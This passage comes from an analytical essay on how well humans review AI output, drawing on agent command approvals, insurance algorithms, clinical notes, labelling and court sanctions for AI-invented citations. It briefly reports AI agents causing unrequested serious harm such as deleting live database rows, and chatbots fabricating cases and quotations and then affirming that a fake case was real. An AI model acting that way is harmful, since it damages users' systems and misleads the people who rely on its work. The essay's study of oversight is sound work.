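Developers at work could do better or worse than these testers. The testers had none of their own files at risk, which probably made them less careful. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, and each saw a clearly dangerous command within a single session, while a real user might go weeks without seeing one. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish a low figure, because it used the same announcement to replace the prompts with automatic checks for most users.

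The study did not vary what the testers stood to lose, so it cannot show whether a larger stake would have helped. Anthropic could have tested this by offering half of the testers a bonus for stopping dangerous commands. With the study's sample size, it would have had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 13.6% to 20%.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded how much harm each session did and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic checks. However, users choose their own mode and may choose it according to the job. Some harmful commands may also have run under a rule the user wrote earlier, in which case the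 user missed the error when writing the rule.

### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

A reviewer who approves 97% of outputs could be excellent or useless. Suppose that three reviewers each see 1,000 outputs and reject 30.

| | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs stopped | Correct outputs stopped | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer, AI wrong 3% of the time | 30 | 30 | 0 | 100% |
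| Reviewer who finds only obvious errors, AI wrong 10% of the time | 100 | 30 | 0 | 30% |
| Reviewer who rejects at random, AI wrong 3% of the time | 30 | 1 | 29 | 3% |

All three have the same approval rate. Only someone who already knows which outputs were wrong can tell these reviewers apart.

Changes in the approval rate are just as ambiguous. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the rate at 93%. A rise from 93% to 97% means the rejection rate fell by more than half. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have given them less to object to. The growing number of rules for routine commands should have lowered the approval rate, because the remaining prompts were riskier on average. The approval rate alone isn't enough to separate these effects.

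### Insurance staff and the predicted length of stay

Extremely short review times can show that reviewers could not have caught certain errors, even without a test using planted errors. An approval rate can't show this. Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each denial, so they could not have caught any error that required opening the patient's file.

The dispute at UnitedHealth, the largest private insurer in Medicare, is more about pressure to agree with the algorithm than about speed. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses an algorithm, nH Predict, to predict how many days of rehabilitation a patient will need by comparing the patient with about six million others in a database. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, a newsletter article critical of the industry, cites reporting by the health news outlet STAT on naviHealth's internal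 documents. They showed a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the algorithm's prediction. Staff who missed the target risked discipline.

For a stay predicted to last 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average over many patients, an employee could let one patient stay longer only by sending another home earlier. Either way, the target would penalize the employee for disagreeing with the algorithm, even when the algorithm was wrong. This tilts the penalties further against disagreement than a speed quota does, because even a reviewer who checks quickly and correctly can miss the target.

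UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides coverage, and calls that claim a "faulty premise" of the lawsuit against it. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. The insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died.

The complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed and that they won about 90% of their appeals. News reports often give the second figure as the algorithm's error rate. If the allegations are right, appeals overturned about 0.18% of denials and upheld about 0.02%, and the other 99.8% were never tested. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the untested denials is probably lower than 90%, but nobody can calculate it from these numbers.

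Figures for all private Medicare plans are more informative. Potter reports that the plans denied 3.2 million requests in 2023, that patients appealed about 12% of the denials, and that more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. Insurers therefore reversed roughly one denial in ten. Some reversals may reflect new records that a doctor sent in later rather than a reviewer's mistake, and the figures include denials made without an algorithm.

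The lawsuit may eventually produce better evidence, because it depends partly on whether the people who signed off actually made the decisions. UnitedHealth's policy documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the court allowed claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith to proceed on that basis.

In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over evaluation, pay and discipline records for the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on such care (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The records go back to November 2017, before the company began using nH Predict, so they could show whether staff faced new penalties for departing from its predictions. The order also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this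 kind of care more than doubled after it began using the algorithm. A higher denial rate, like a high approval rate for commands, does not by itself show how many decisions were wrong.

A verdict is a long way off. In May 2026 the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until the end of December to ask for class-action status and said the case should be ready for trial by December 2027. A *Scheduling Order* (2026) in September moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to October 14 and told both sides to propose new dates for later steps, so the trial may also be delayed. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit, in which a separate *Scheduling Order* (2026) set an October 15 deadline for the plaintiffs' expert reports. Cigna was still fighting its case in late September, according to Potter.

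### Caseworkers who must explain a rejection

Critics of a UK Home Office tool for immigration cases say that officials must write down a reason when they reject its recommendation, but not when they accept it. If they are right, the extra writing may discourage officials from objecting, as having to type a correction did for reviewers in Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment.

A low rejection rate is especially hard to interpret when officials must give a written reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one. The recommendations might be good, or officials with a queue of cases might not want to spend several minutes defending each objection. The Home Office could find out by dropping the requirement for a random half of cases. If rejections rose in that half, a second caseworker could judge whether the additional ones were justified. Asking for a reason in a random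 sample of both acceptances and rejections would keep a record of officials' thinking without making rejection more work than acceptance.

### Doctors who correct machine-made notes

The best evidence that human review can work comes from medicine. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) studied 217 notes dictated by 144 doctors at two American health organisations. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the doctor reviewed and signed the result. The researchers checked the text at each stage against their own careful transcript of the recording and counted the remaining errors. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly affect the patient's future care, for example by changing "inadequate evaluation" to "adequate evaluation".

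| | Software's draft | After the transcriptionist | After the doctor signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per 100 words | 7.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Clinically significant errors, all notes | 468 | 41 | 21 |
| Notes with a clinically significant error | 63.6% | 14.7% | 7.8% |

In *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) cite the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% in the share of notes with a clinically significant error as evidence that human review makes a meaningful difference. It does, but most of the fall came at the transcriptionist's stage, before anyone signed. That stage accounted for 106 of the 121 fewer notes with such an error. A hospital that kept the signature but dismissed the transcriptionist could not expect the same result.

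The doctors still did much better than the testers who approved dangerous commands. They cut the clinically significant errors that the transcriptionists had left from 41 to 21, while minor errors fell by only 27%, which suggests that they were reading for meaning and fixing what mattered. They also had a harder job than the transcriptionists, who had already removed the easy errors and could replay the recording. A doctor who signed the next day probably relied on memory.

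Doctors have more reason to check than a hired tester does. They know the patient, and they may have to rely on the note at the next visit or defend it in court. The transcriptionists had a different reason, because finding errors was their job and they had no patients waiting. The study cannot separate the effect of these incentives from differences in time, skill and access to the recording.

Newer systems listen to the whole consultation and summarize it, so they can omit or invent details as well as mishear words. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied a 2024 pilot in which 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis used such a system for 7,545 notes. The doctors rated 356 of the drafts and found a potentially serious error in 5.3% of those rated. One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes.

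Of the 960 notes with editing records, doctors signed 14.9% without changing a word. Many of these may have needed no changes, since the doctors found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they rated. They probably also edited many notes that were already acceptable. If serious errors were as common in the unedited notes as in the rest, about 8 notes in 1,000 would have entered the record unedited with a serious error. The true number could be lower, because doctors presumably left alone the drafts that looked right, or higher, because an edited note can still contain an error. The 5.3% rate of serious errors used in this estimate also excludes any the doctors failed to notice, since they were rating drafts of their own consultations.

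One doctor changed an average of 1.9% of the words, and another changed 69.3%. Specialty and writing style explain some of the variation among doctors, so a hospital can't assume that the doctor who edits least is the least careful.

Other studies suggest that the edits are often substantial. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians frequently corrected names, doses and details of tests, although they also spent effort rearranging text. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, those who faced more scrutiny over billing and legal liability reported putting more effort into corrections. This is consistent with larger stakes leading to more checking, but these clinicians also had more complicated reasoning to record, which would require more editing even without the risk of an audit or lawsuit.

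O'Kane and colleagues note that omissions can be harder to spot than wrong statements, because the reader has to remember something that isn't on the page. Even a doctor with a strong incentive and plenty of time could miss a symptom that the patient mentioned once and the draft left out.

### Replies to patients

Many American hospitals also use AI to draft replies to patients' messages. In a simulation described in Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems*, doctors judged 58% of drafts acceptable as written and 7% unsafe to send unedited. The drafts came from GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Current systems probably make fewer such errors, which would also give busy doctors less reason to look for them.

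In early trials with real patients, clinicians mostly declined to use AI-drafted responses. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports average use of 12% to 20% in several hospitals, rising to about 36% in the follow-up to one trial. In that trial, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also found that clinicians nearly always needed to edit a draft before sending it.

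If 7% of drafts were unsafe and clinicians chose at random which 2.6% to send nearly unedited, about two drafts in 1,000 would reach patients unsafe and nearly unedited. Clinicians presumably choose better than that. But an edited draft can still be unsafe, because a doctor can shorten the greeting and leave in a wrong dose.

Doctors probably rejected so many drafts because rejection was easy. A developer who refuses a command holds up the agent, but a doctor can simply write three sentences of their own. Repairing the draft may be slower than starting again. One trial in Hu and colleagues' review found that doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a much larger study, of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors, which also suggests that doctors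 can lose time to the AI's mistakes.

Hospitals sometimes add to reviewers' workload by generating unnecessary drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) describes a New York health system whose software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that went unanswered. Staff used 19.4% of the drafts. They would have more time to read each draft if the software produced them only for messages that need an answer.

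### Labellers paid by the item

People who judge AI answers for use in training face a direct trade-off between speed and care. If a labeller earns 50 cents per judgement, and skimming an answer takes one minute while checking it properly takes three, the labeller earns $30 an hour by skimming and $10 by checking. The extra two minutes spent checking an answer cost the labeller $1 in lost earnings, twice what the judgement pays.

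Yin and colleagues propose basing bonuses on planted errors, which could also be used to set penalties here. If 5% of items have a known mistake and careful checking raises the chance of catching it by 50 percentage points, skimming leads to one extra failure in every 40 items. Skipping a check saves the labeller $1, so each failure would have to cost them more than $40, the pay for 80 items, to deter skimming. Withholding the 50 cents paid for the failed item would have almost no effect. The threat of losing the job might be enough if labellers believed it.

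An employer who instead rewards labellers for agreeing with one another may still miss errors, because people who skim may all be fooled by the same answer. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. Labellers who share that habit would often be rewarded for approving the same well-written mistakes.

A labeller's missed error can also affect more than one document. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which poor oversight enters training and shapes later systems. If developers train an agent on approvals given without thought, the agent learns what people click on rather than what they would have accepted after reading it.

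### Measuring whether anyone checks

The catch rate on planted errors is the most direct measure of checking, but Anthropic's study planted only one error per person, so its rate describes the group and can't show how individuals differ. A catch rate of 13.6% could mean that everyone catches about one dangerous command in seven, or that about one person in seven catches all of them and the rest catch none. An employer would want to change the working conditions in the first case and who does the reviewing in the second.

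Measuring an individual reviewer takes more planted errors. A reviewer who catches 60 out of 100 has a true catch rate between about 50% and 70%. If 5% of outputs contain a planted error and the reviewer sees 100 outputs a day, reaching 100 planted errors takes 20 working days. The employer also has to count the reviewer's false alarms on outputs known to be correct. The planted errors should include both subtle and obvious ones, and the system must remove each one before it can take effect. Changing only the text on the screen, as Anthropic did, is one safe method. A hospital that planted a wrong dose would have to be certain it never reached the patient's record.

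Review time takes less effort to collect but is easier to misread. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the median time between a note's return to the doctor and the signature was over 23 hours, nearly all of which the doctor must have spent on other things. Even the time a document is open on the screen may include a phone call. Very short times are more informative. The average dictation in that study was 507 words, which takes about two minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so a doctor who signs one 15 seconds after opening it has not read it all.

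Comparing review time with difficulty is more useful than averaging review times. A developer who spends ten seconds on a two-line change and ten seconds on a 400-line change is probably not reading the second one. A reviewer who reads the output spends more time on it when it is long, unfamiliar or high-risk. This pattern is harder to fake than a high average, although it doesn't show that the reviewer reached the right answer.

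Only an independent audit of approved outputs can find the real errors that reviewers missed, and audits are expensive when errors are rare. If an AI system is wrong 2% of the time and reviewers catch 60% of its errors, fewer than one in 100 approved outputs is wrong. An auditor would have to recheck about 3,700 approvals to find 30 missed errors. Auditors also miss errors. In a subset of Zhou and colleagues' notes, two trained annotators each overlooked about a fifth of the errors the other had marked. An employer can therefore use planted errors to track the catch rate from month to month, and a smaller audit with two independent readers to check that the planted errors resemble the system's real mistakes.

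## Court filings: what happens when the person who signs is punished

Lawyers face a more direct threat of punishment than doctors who sign machine-made notes or developers who approve an agent's commands. If a lawyer files a brief that cites a case invented by a chatbot, the judge can fine the lawyer, remove them from the case or refer them for discipline, usually in a public decision. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, had collected 2,334 decisions about invented material by late November 2026. These decisions give a good picture of what happens to signers who get caught, but it is much harder to tell whether the penalties make other lawyers check their filings.

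### What a lawyer's signature certifies

In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that, after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. Signing a filing in New York's state courts carries a similar certification, according to *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* (Rovini, 2026). This duty predates ChatGPT and applies whether a person or an AI wrote the draft. Proposals in some states would make it more explicit. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), the State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, and Texas has proposed requiring signers to vouch for their citations and quotations.

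Lawyers who sign filings carelessly are not always punished. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes a split among federal appeals courts over the standard for sanctions when the judge, rather than the opponent, raises the issue. Most of these courts ask whether a reasonable lawyer would have done the same thing, but the Second Circuit, which covers New York, requires bad faith. David Schwartz filed a motion there with three invented cases supplied by his client, Michael Cohen. Schwartz had assumed that another lawyer found them. The judge saw at most "extreme carelessness," so imposed no sanction.

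### How a fake case comes to light

*Mata v. Avianca*, the first well-known case, began as a passenger's injury claim against an airline. The passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for research, and Avianca's lawyers then told the court that they could not find seven of the cited decisions. When the judge demanded copies, the passenger's lawyers produced texts that ChatGPT had also written. One of the lawyers had asked the chatbot whether a case was real, and it had said yes. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* stresses that the judge punished them partly for standing by the fake cases after the challenge.

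Opponents also pointed out the fake citations in a New York foreclosure appeal that Rovini describes. The borrower's opening brief cited six nonexistent cases, and the bank asked for sanctions. The borrower's side eventually cited at least 23, more than half of them after it knew of the problem. In other cases, the judge or a law clerk finds the fakes while preparing a decision.

A nonexistent case is fairly easy to expose, because anyone with access to a legal database can search for it. An invented quotation from a real case takes longer to catch, and noticing that a real case doesn't support the argument may require reading it carefully.

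### From a $5,000 fine to suspensions and bans

Vaquill AI, which sells legal data, summarises the orders in 19 American cases in its *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026). The table shows nine of them.

| Case | Date | What the lawyers lost |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* | June 2023 | $5,000, shared by two lawyers and their firm |
| *People v. Crabill* | November 2023 | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days to serve |
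| *Wadsworth v. Walmart* | February 2025 | Drafter: $3,000 and removal from the case. Two signers who had not read the motions: $1,000 each |
| *Johnson v. Dunn* | July 2025 | Three lawyers: public reprimand, removal from the case and referral to the state bar |
| *Noland v. Land of the Free* | September 2025 | $10,000 |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* | December 2025 and March 2026 | $110,204 across two lawyers |
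| *Whiting v. City of Athens* | March 2026 | Two lawyers: $15,000 each, plus the other side's fees on appeal |
| *Lnu v. Blanche* | June 2026 | Two lawyers: $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from the Ninth Circuit |
| *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* | June 2026 | Two lawyers: fines of $2,500 and $3,500 and a two-year ban from the district |

In *Couvrette*, an Oregon court charged $500 for each of 15 invented cases and $1,000 for each of eight real authorities given fabricated quotations, a total of $15,500. It added $94,704 for the opponents' legal fees and dismissed the claims permanently. The court was particularly angry that amended briefs had deleted the fake citations but kept the statements of law that depended on them.

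These penalties are far from typical. Vaquill AI (2026) also counted the American entries in Charlotin's database in October 2026. Of 587 decisions involving a lawyer, 158 recorded a sum of money, with a median of $3,000, and 116 recorded a professional sanction. Many of the rest were warnings. The two lawyers whom a Delaware magistrate judge sanctioned in November 2026 faced penalties of $3,000, less than the *Mata* fine three years earlier. The usual penalty for a signer may have changed little, even though the harshest penalties have become much harsher.

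A small fine can still cause lasting damage. Calvert reports in *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026) that a Massachusetts judge refused in May 2026 to let a Florida lawyer appear in a case because of the lawyer's part in the *Wadsworth* filings the year before. Artigliere and Hamilton report in *Reasonable or Overreach?* that the judge in *Johnson v. Dunn* required each sanctioned lawyer to show the sanctions order to every client, colleague, opposing lawyer and presiding judge in their active cases. Many lawyers would probably prefer a $5,000 fine to that disclosure.

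### Did the penalties make lawyers check?

For two years, sanctions did not seem to make lawyers more careful. Vaquill AI counted 4 American decisions about invented material in lawyers' filings in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Several judges concluded that the fines were too small. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) also treat the growth as evidence against the prediction that well-publicised sanctions would make people more careful.

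The number of cases worldwide then began to fall. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives Charlotin's count as 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin credits the fall mostly to better AI models and tools, not to fear of punishment.

Lawyers were using AI much more during the earlier rise, so the rise doesn't show that penalties failed. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints it examined from Santa Clara County in 2026, compared with almost none in 2022, although its estimates varied widely with the detector's settings.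 If the number of AI-assisted briefs triples while the number with fake citations doubles, the share with fake citations falls by a third.

A somewhat better test is to compare lawyers with people who represent themselves. Both use chatbots, but only lawyers have a licence to lose. If the growing threat to their careers had made lawyers check chatbot output, their share of the cases should have fallen. Pfefferkorn's *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* reports that in October 2025 the database had 114 American cases involving lawyers and 160 involving self-represented people, so lawyers accounted for 42%. Over the next year the database gained about 473 cases involving lawyers and 725 involving self-represented people, so the lawyers' share of the new cases was 39%.

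That is a small drop for a year in which courts imposed most of their heaviest penalties, and the penalties may not have caused it. *Pro Se Automation* found that people without lawyers filed 16.8% of non-prisoner federal civil cases in the 2025 fiscal year, up from about 11% historically. More self-represented litigants would lower the lawyers' share even if no lawyer became more careful. But lawyers may have taken up AI faster than the public, which would hide some deterrence. Self-represented people can also lose their case or have to pay costs, so they are an imperfect comparison group.

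A penalty can only influence briefs that lawyers have not yet filed, and courts are slow. In *Doiban*, an Oregon appeal, the other side pointed out the fake citations in April 2025, and the court imposed its $10,000 penalty in March 2026. Many of the decisions from mid-2026 must therefore concern briefs from 2025. The suspensions and bans of June 2026 came too late to explain a fall that began in the second quarter.

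The same delay weakens Charlotin's explanation, because models released in 2026 came too late to improve briefs filed in 2025. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. The oldest models invented about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.2% for the best version from mid-2024, but was 6.6% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Newer models also put more citations into each document. Lawyers may have switched to better tools than the free version of ChatGPT, and models have continued to improve since the experiment, so Charlotin could still be right about the latest briefs.

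A sanction doesn't always stop a lawyer from filing false citations again. The lead lawyer in *Coomer v. Lindell* was sanctioned in 2025 for a brief with nearly thirty defective citations and again in 2026 for another false one. The judge said the earlier sanctions had had "little, if any, remedial impact", as quoted in Reason's *AI in Court*. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers with more than one case, including one who had four in 30 days. These are only the failures, and nobody has counted the lawyers who have checked every citation since being sanctioned.

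Some of these lawyers probably lacked time more than motive. Pfefferkorn found that 90% of the firms involved were solo practices or had 25 lawyers or fewer. Such firms handle much ordinary litigation, so the figure doesn't prove that they are more careless than large ones. But they have fewer people to read a draft, and the *Mata* lawyers said that their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Large firms have also filed invented citations. Calvert notes that Sullivan & Cromwell, a well-known Wall Street firm, apologised in April 2026 for a filing that contained them.

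### How much of the fall is real

Charlotin adds many decisions to the database weeks or months after courts issue them, so the counts for recent quarters are always too low. The database listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. Robert's later figures imply that about 1,406 of the cases now listed date from before April. If the 435 second-quarter cases were spread evenly, about 225 more date from 1 April to 17 May. The database was therefore missing about 175 of the cases it now lists for the period up to 17 May. A gap that size today would be larger than the fourth quarter's entire count of 117.

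There is some evidence of a real slowdown. Charlotin added about five cases a day, of any decision date, between mid-May and 10 October, and about 3.4 a day from then until late November. Unless he was searching less, courts were probably issuing fewer such decisions. The 6% drop from the first quarter to the second is also stronger evidence than the later drops, because he has had more time to find cases from those quarters.

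Courts might issue fewer decisions about fake citations even as filings misstate the law more often. Calvert quotes the Fifth Circuit, which observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements attributed to real cases. In *United States v. Farris*, a court-appointed lawyer used an AI tool sold for legal research. Every case in the briefs existed, but the briefs contained three invented quotations and misstated two rulings. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from fabricated quotations but left the false statements of law in the brief.

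Both sanctions and better tools could produce this pattern. A lawyer who fears a fine may search for each case name, find that the case exists and stop there. That prevents the most embarrassing mistake with the least effort. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Ninth Circuit said in *Lnu v. Blanche* that such a check isn't enough and that a competent lawyer "must also read and reason". But a court will find it much harder to catch a lawyer who hasn't reasoned than one who has cited a nonexistent case.

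Part of the rise in 2025 may also come from people noticing more fake citations, since Charlotin started the database only in April 2025 and publicity about *Mata* taught judges and lawyers what to look for. If judges have since tired of the subject and now correct some fake citations without writing about them, that would contribute to the fall.

### The chance of getting caught

A court filing carries the signer's name, so the chance that an error is traced to the signer depends almost entirely on whether anyone discovers it. Nobody knows how often errors are discovered. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that "we are only seeing the instances when someone got caught" and the court reported it.

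Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026), from a company that sells software to law firms, counts about 955 documented cases among some 40 million American court cases filed since January 2023. That is about one in 42,000, but the tracing probability also depends on how many fakes went unnoticed. If one court case in 10,000 contained an invented citation, there would be 4,000 such cases, and courts would have documented 24% of them. If the rate were one in 1,000, that share would be only 2.4%.

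A lawyer who files a fake citation is probably much more likely to be caught in federal court. According to UNC Law Library, Charlotin's database had about 720 federal cases and 340 state ones at the start of June 2026. Yet state trial courts handle the overwhelming majority of American cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025) points out that their opinions rarely reach Westlaw, one of the two main legal databases. A fake citation in a county court may therefore escape notice, or a judge may catch it without anyone outside the courtroom learning of it, which still hurts the lawyer but does little to warn others.

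A rough calculation suggests that ordinary fines give lawyers only a weak reason to check citations. Suppose courts catch one fake citation in ten. About 27% of the American lawyers in the database had to pay something, and the median payment was $3,000. Using that median, the expected fine for a brief that contains a fake citation is 0.1 × 0.27 × $3,000, or about $80. If the lawyer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the brief contains one, the expected fine falls to $16. For a lawyer who charges $300 an hour, spending 20 minutes searching for the citations costs $100, and reading the cases costs far more. Rare six-figure awards raise the average fine, but lawyers who check probably do so more to protect their reputation, their client's case or their own standards than to avoid a fine.

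### Signers who were spared, and judges

Courts disagree about signers who did not write the brief. To join a case, an out-of-state lawyer usually needs a local lawyer, who may do little except file the papers. The Delaware lawyer, who was local counsel, escaped a sanction after receiving the brief at the last minute, Law360 reported. Five months earlier, the Mississippi court in *Withers* had removed two local lawyers from the case and fined them $1,000 each for filings they had neither drafted nor reviewed. Another court imposed a $14,000 sanction on a local lawyer who had not meaningfully supervised an outside colleague, according to Reason.

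Excusing signers who had no time to read may be fair, but it also gives them a reason to receive briefs late. A local lawyer who gets a draft an hour before the deadline has a fairly good excuse, while one who gets it a week early and ignores it has none. Courts could avoid this by expecting the local lawyer to ask for more time or refuse to sign, though either would annoy the colleague who provides the work.

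Judges also reduce penalties for lawyers who admit their errors. In *After the Hallucination*, Feldman (2026) reviewed 100 recent American cases and found that serious consequences were markedly less common when lawyers promptly admitted the error, and more common when they gave misleading explanations or blamed someone else. Lawyers who made smaller mistakes may find it easier to confess, so candour may not explain all of the difference. Lighter penalties encourage lawyers to correct the record quickly, but they also weaken the incentive to check for anyone who is prepared to apologise. Judges impose some of the largest penalties more for the cover-up than for the missed error.

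Judges are final reviewers too, and nobody can fine them for approving an order that cites a fake case. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, a study of public defenders, cites a tracker that had linked 16 judges and 509 attorneys to invented citations by April 2026. The lower count for judges doesn't show that they check well without the threat of a fine, because nobody knows how many orders they draft with AI, and a judge's mistake usually becomes public only if a party complains or appeals.

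Some of the judges' errors start with lawyers, because busy judges often ask the winning side to draft the order. Ars Technica's *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* describes a Georgia divorce case in which a trial court adopted fake citations from a lawyer's proposed order. Once a judge signs such an order, a later reader may find the fake case in a genuine court document. Even the warning in *Mata* had this effect for a few days, because Judge Castel attached one of the invented opinions to his decision. According to UNC Law Library, the legal databases Westlaw and Lexis at first displayed the invented text with working links to other fake cases.

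### The opponent as checker

Unlike the signer, the opposing lawyer gains from finding a fake case in a brief. The opposing lawyer can use it at once to discredit the other side's argument, and may win the lawsuit as a result. A signer who misses a fake case loses something only if somebody else finds it. The opposing lawyer also has to read the brief anyway, knows the area of law and usually has access to a legal database.

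The reward for opponents can be large. The opponents in *Couvrette* recovered $94,704 in fees, and the court dismissed the claims against them. In *ByoPlanet v. Johansson*, a Florida court awarded opponents $85,568. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a judge in a Massachusetts insurance dispute barred a California lawyer from the case and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

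Most opponents receive much less. Rodriguez notes that Rule 11 fines ordinarily go to the court, and that judges have awarded fees to the other side in only a limited number of cases. An opponent who asks for Rule 11 sanctions must first give the signer 21 days to withdraw the filing, so a signer can wait to see whether anyone complains and then withdraw it. Rodriguez would abolish this grace period for invented citations and make it easier for courts to compensate the people who had to deal with them.

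A lawyer who expects to win has little reason to look up the other side's cases. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal, 21 of the 23 quotations in the opening brief were fabricated. The lawyer who filed it had used ChatGPT to improve the draft and other AI systems to check it, but had not read the result. The other side won, and the court agreed that the appeal was frivolous. But it refused to award legal fees, partly because the winners had not alerted it to the fake citations and seemed to have learned of them only from the court's order.

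ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* reports that other courts have since criticised lawyers for the same failure. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minnesota judge called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not looked up the nonexistent cases the other side cited. The judge said that lawyers must do a basic check of their opponents' citations, but did not sanction this lawyer, who had cited nothing false. A federal court in Mississippi and the Seventh Circuit in Chicago have recently made similar complaints. The California appeals court in the dog custody case went further in March 2026 and held it against the client that the lawyer had not objected to the fake cases.

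Refusing fees seems a sensible way to motivate opponents to check citations, because it takes away a reward without punishing them for someone else's lie. The dog case is harsher, since the client lost an argument through a mistake by two lawyers and a court. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told ABA Journal that sanctioning lawyers whose own submissions are accurate would be a "slippery slope". Another question is who should pay for the checking. A chatbot can produce a page of citations in seconds, but an opponent may need hours to check them at their own client's expense. If courts rely on opponents to check citations, signers may feel even less need to check their own.

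Opposing lawyers also miss errors, for the same reasons signers do. In *Withers*, lawyers on both sides had filed invented cases, and someone who doesn't check their own brief is unlikely to check the other side's. Automated tools could make checking easier. The best system that Liu and colleagues tested, built on GPT-5, found 84% of planted citation errors, but judging by its scores, only about four in ten of its warnings were correct. It reliably caught nonexistent cases but missed nearly half of the wrong page references.

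When the opponent has no lawyer, there may be no effective check. Liu and colleagues point out that self-represented people often can't afford commercial databases and may not know that AI can invent a case. Free Law Project, the nonprofit Hicks writes for, offers free tools for comparing citations with real court records. A tenant or debtor can use them to find out that a case in the other side's brief doesn't exist. But judging whether a real case supports the argument takes legal knowledge that many self-represented people don't have.

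## Mock juries and accident cases: whom people blame for a missed error

A judge who finds a made-up case cited in a brief can see who signed the brief. Blame is harder to predict when a radiologist and an AI system have both examined a scan, because jurors must decide whether the radiologist was reasonable to follow or overrule the AI. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, most malpractice claims settle privately or take years to reach court. Real verdicts therefore offer little guidance, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors in hypothetical cases.

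### When the radiologist and the AI disagree

In 2025 Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published in the journal NEJM AI an experiment with 1,334 American adults. Participants read about a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in a stroke patient's brain or lung cancer in a patient who later died. They decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

The researchers randomly gave each participant one of five versions. One did not mention AI. In two others the AI had also missed the problem, and in the remaining two it had correctly flagged it. One version in each pair also disclosed how often the AI is wrong when it gives that result.

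| What participants read | Found the radiologist at fault, brain bleed | Found the radiologist at fault, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, error rate disclosed | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, error rate disclosed | 48.8% | 73.1% |

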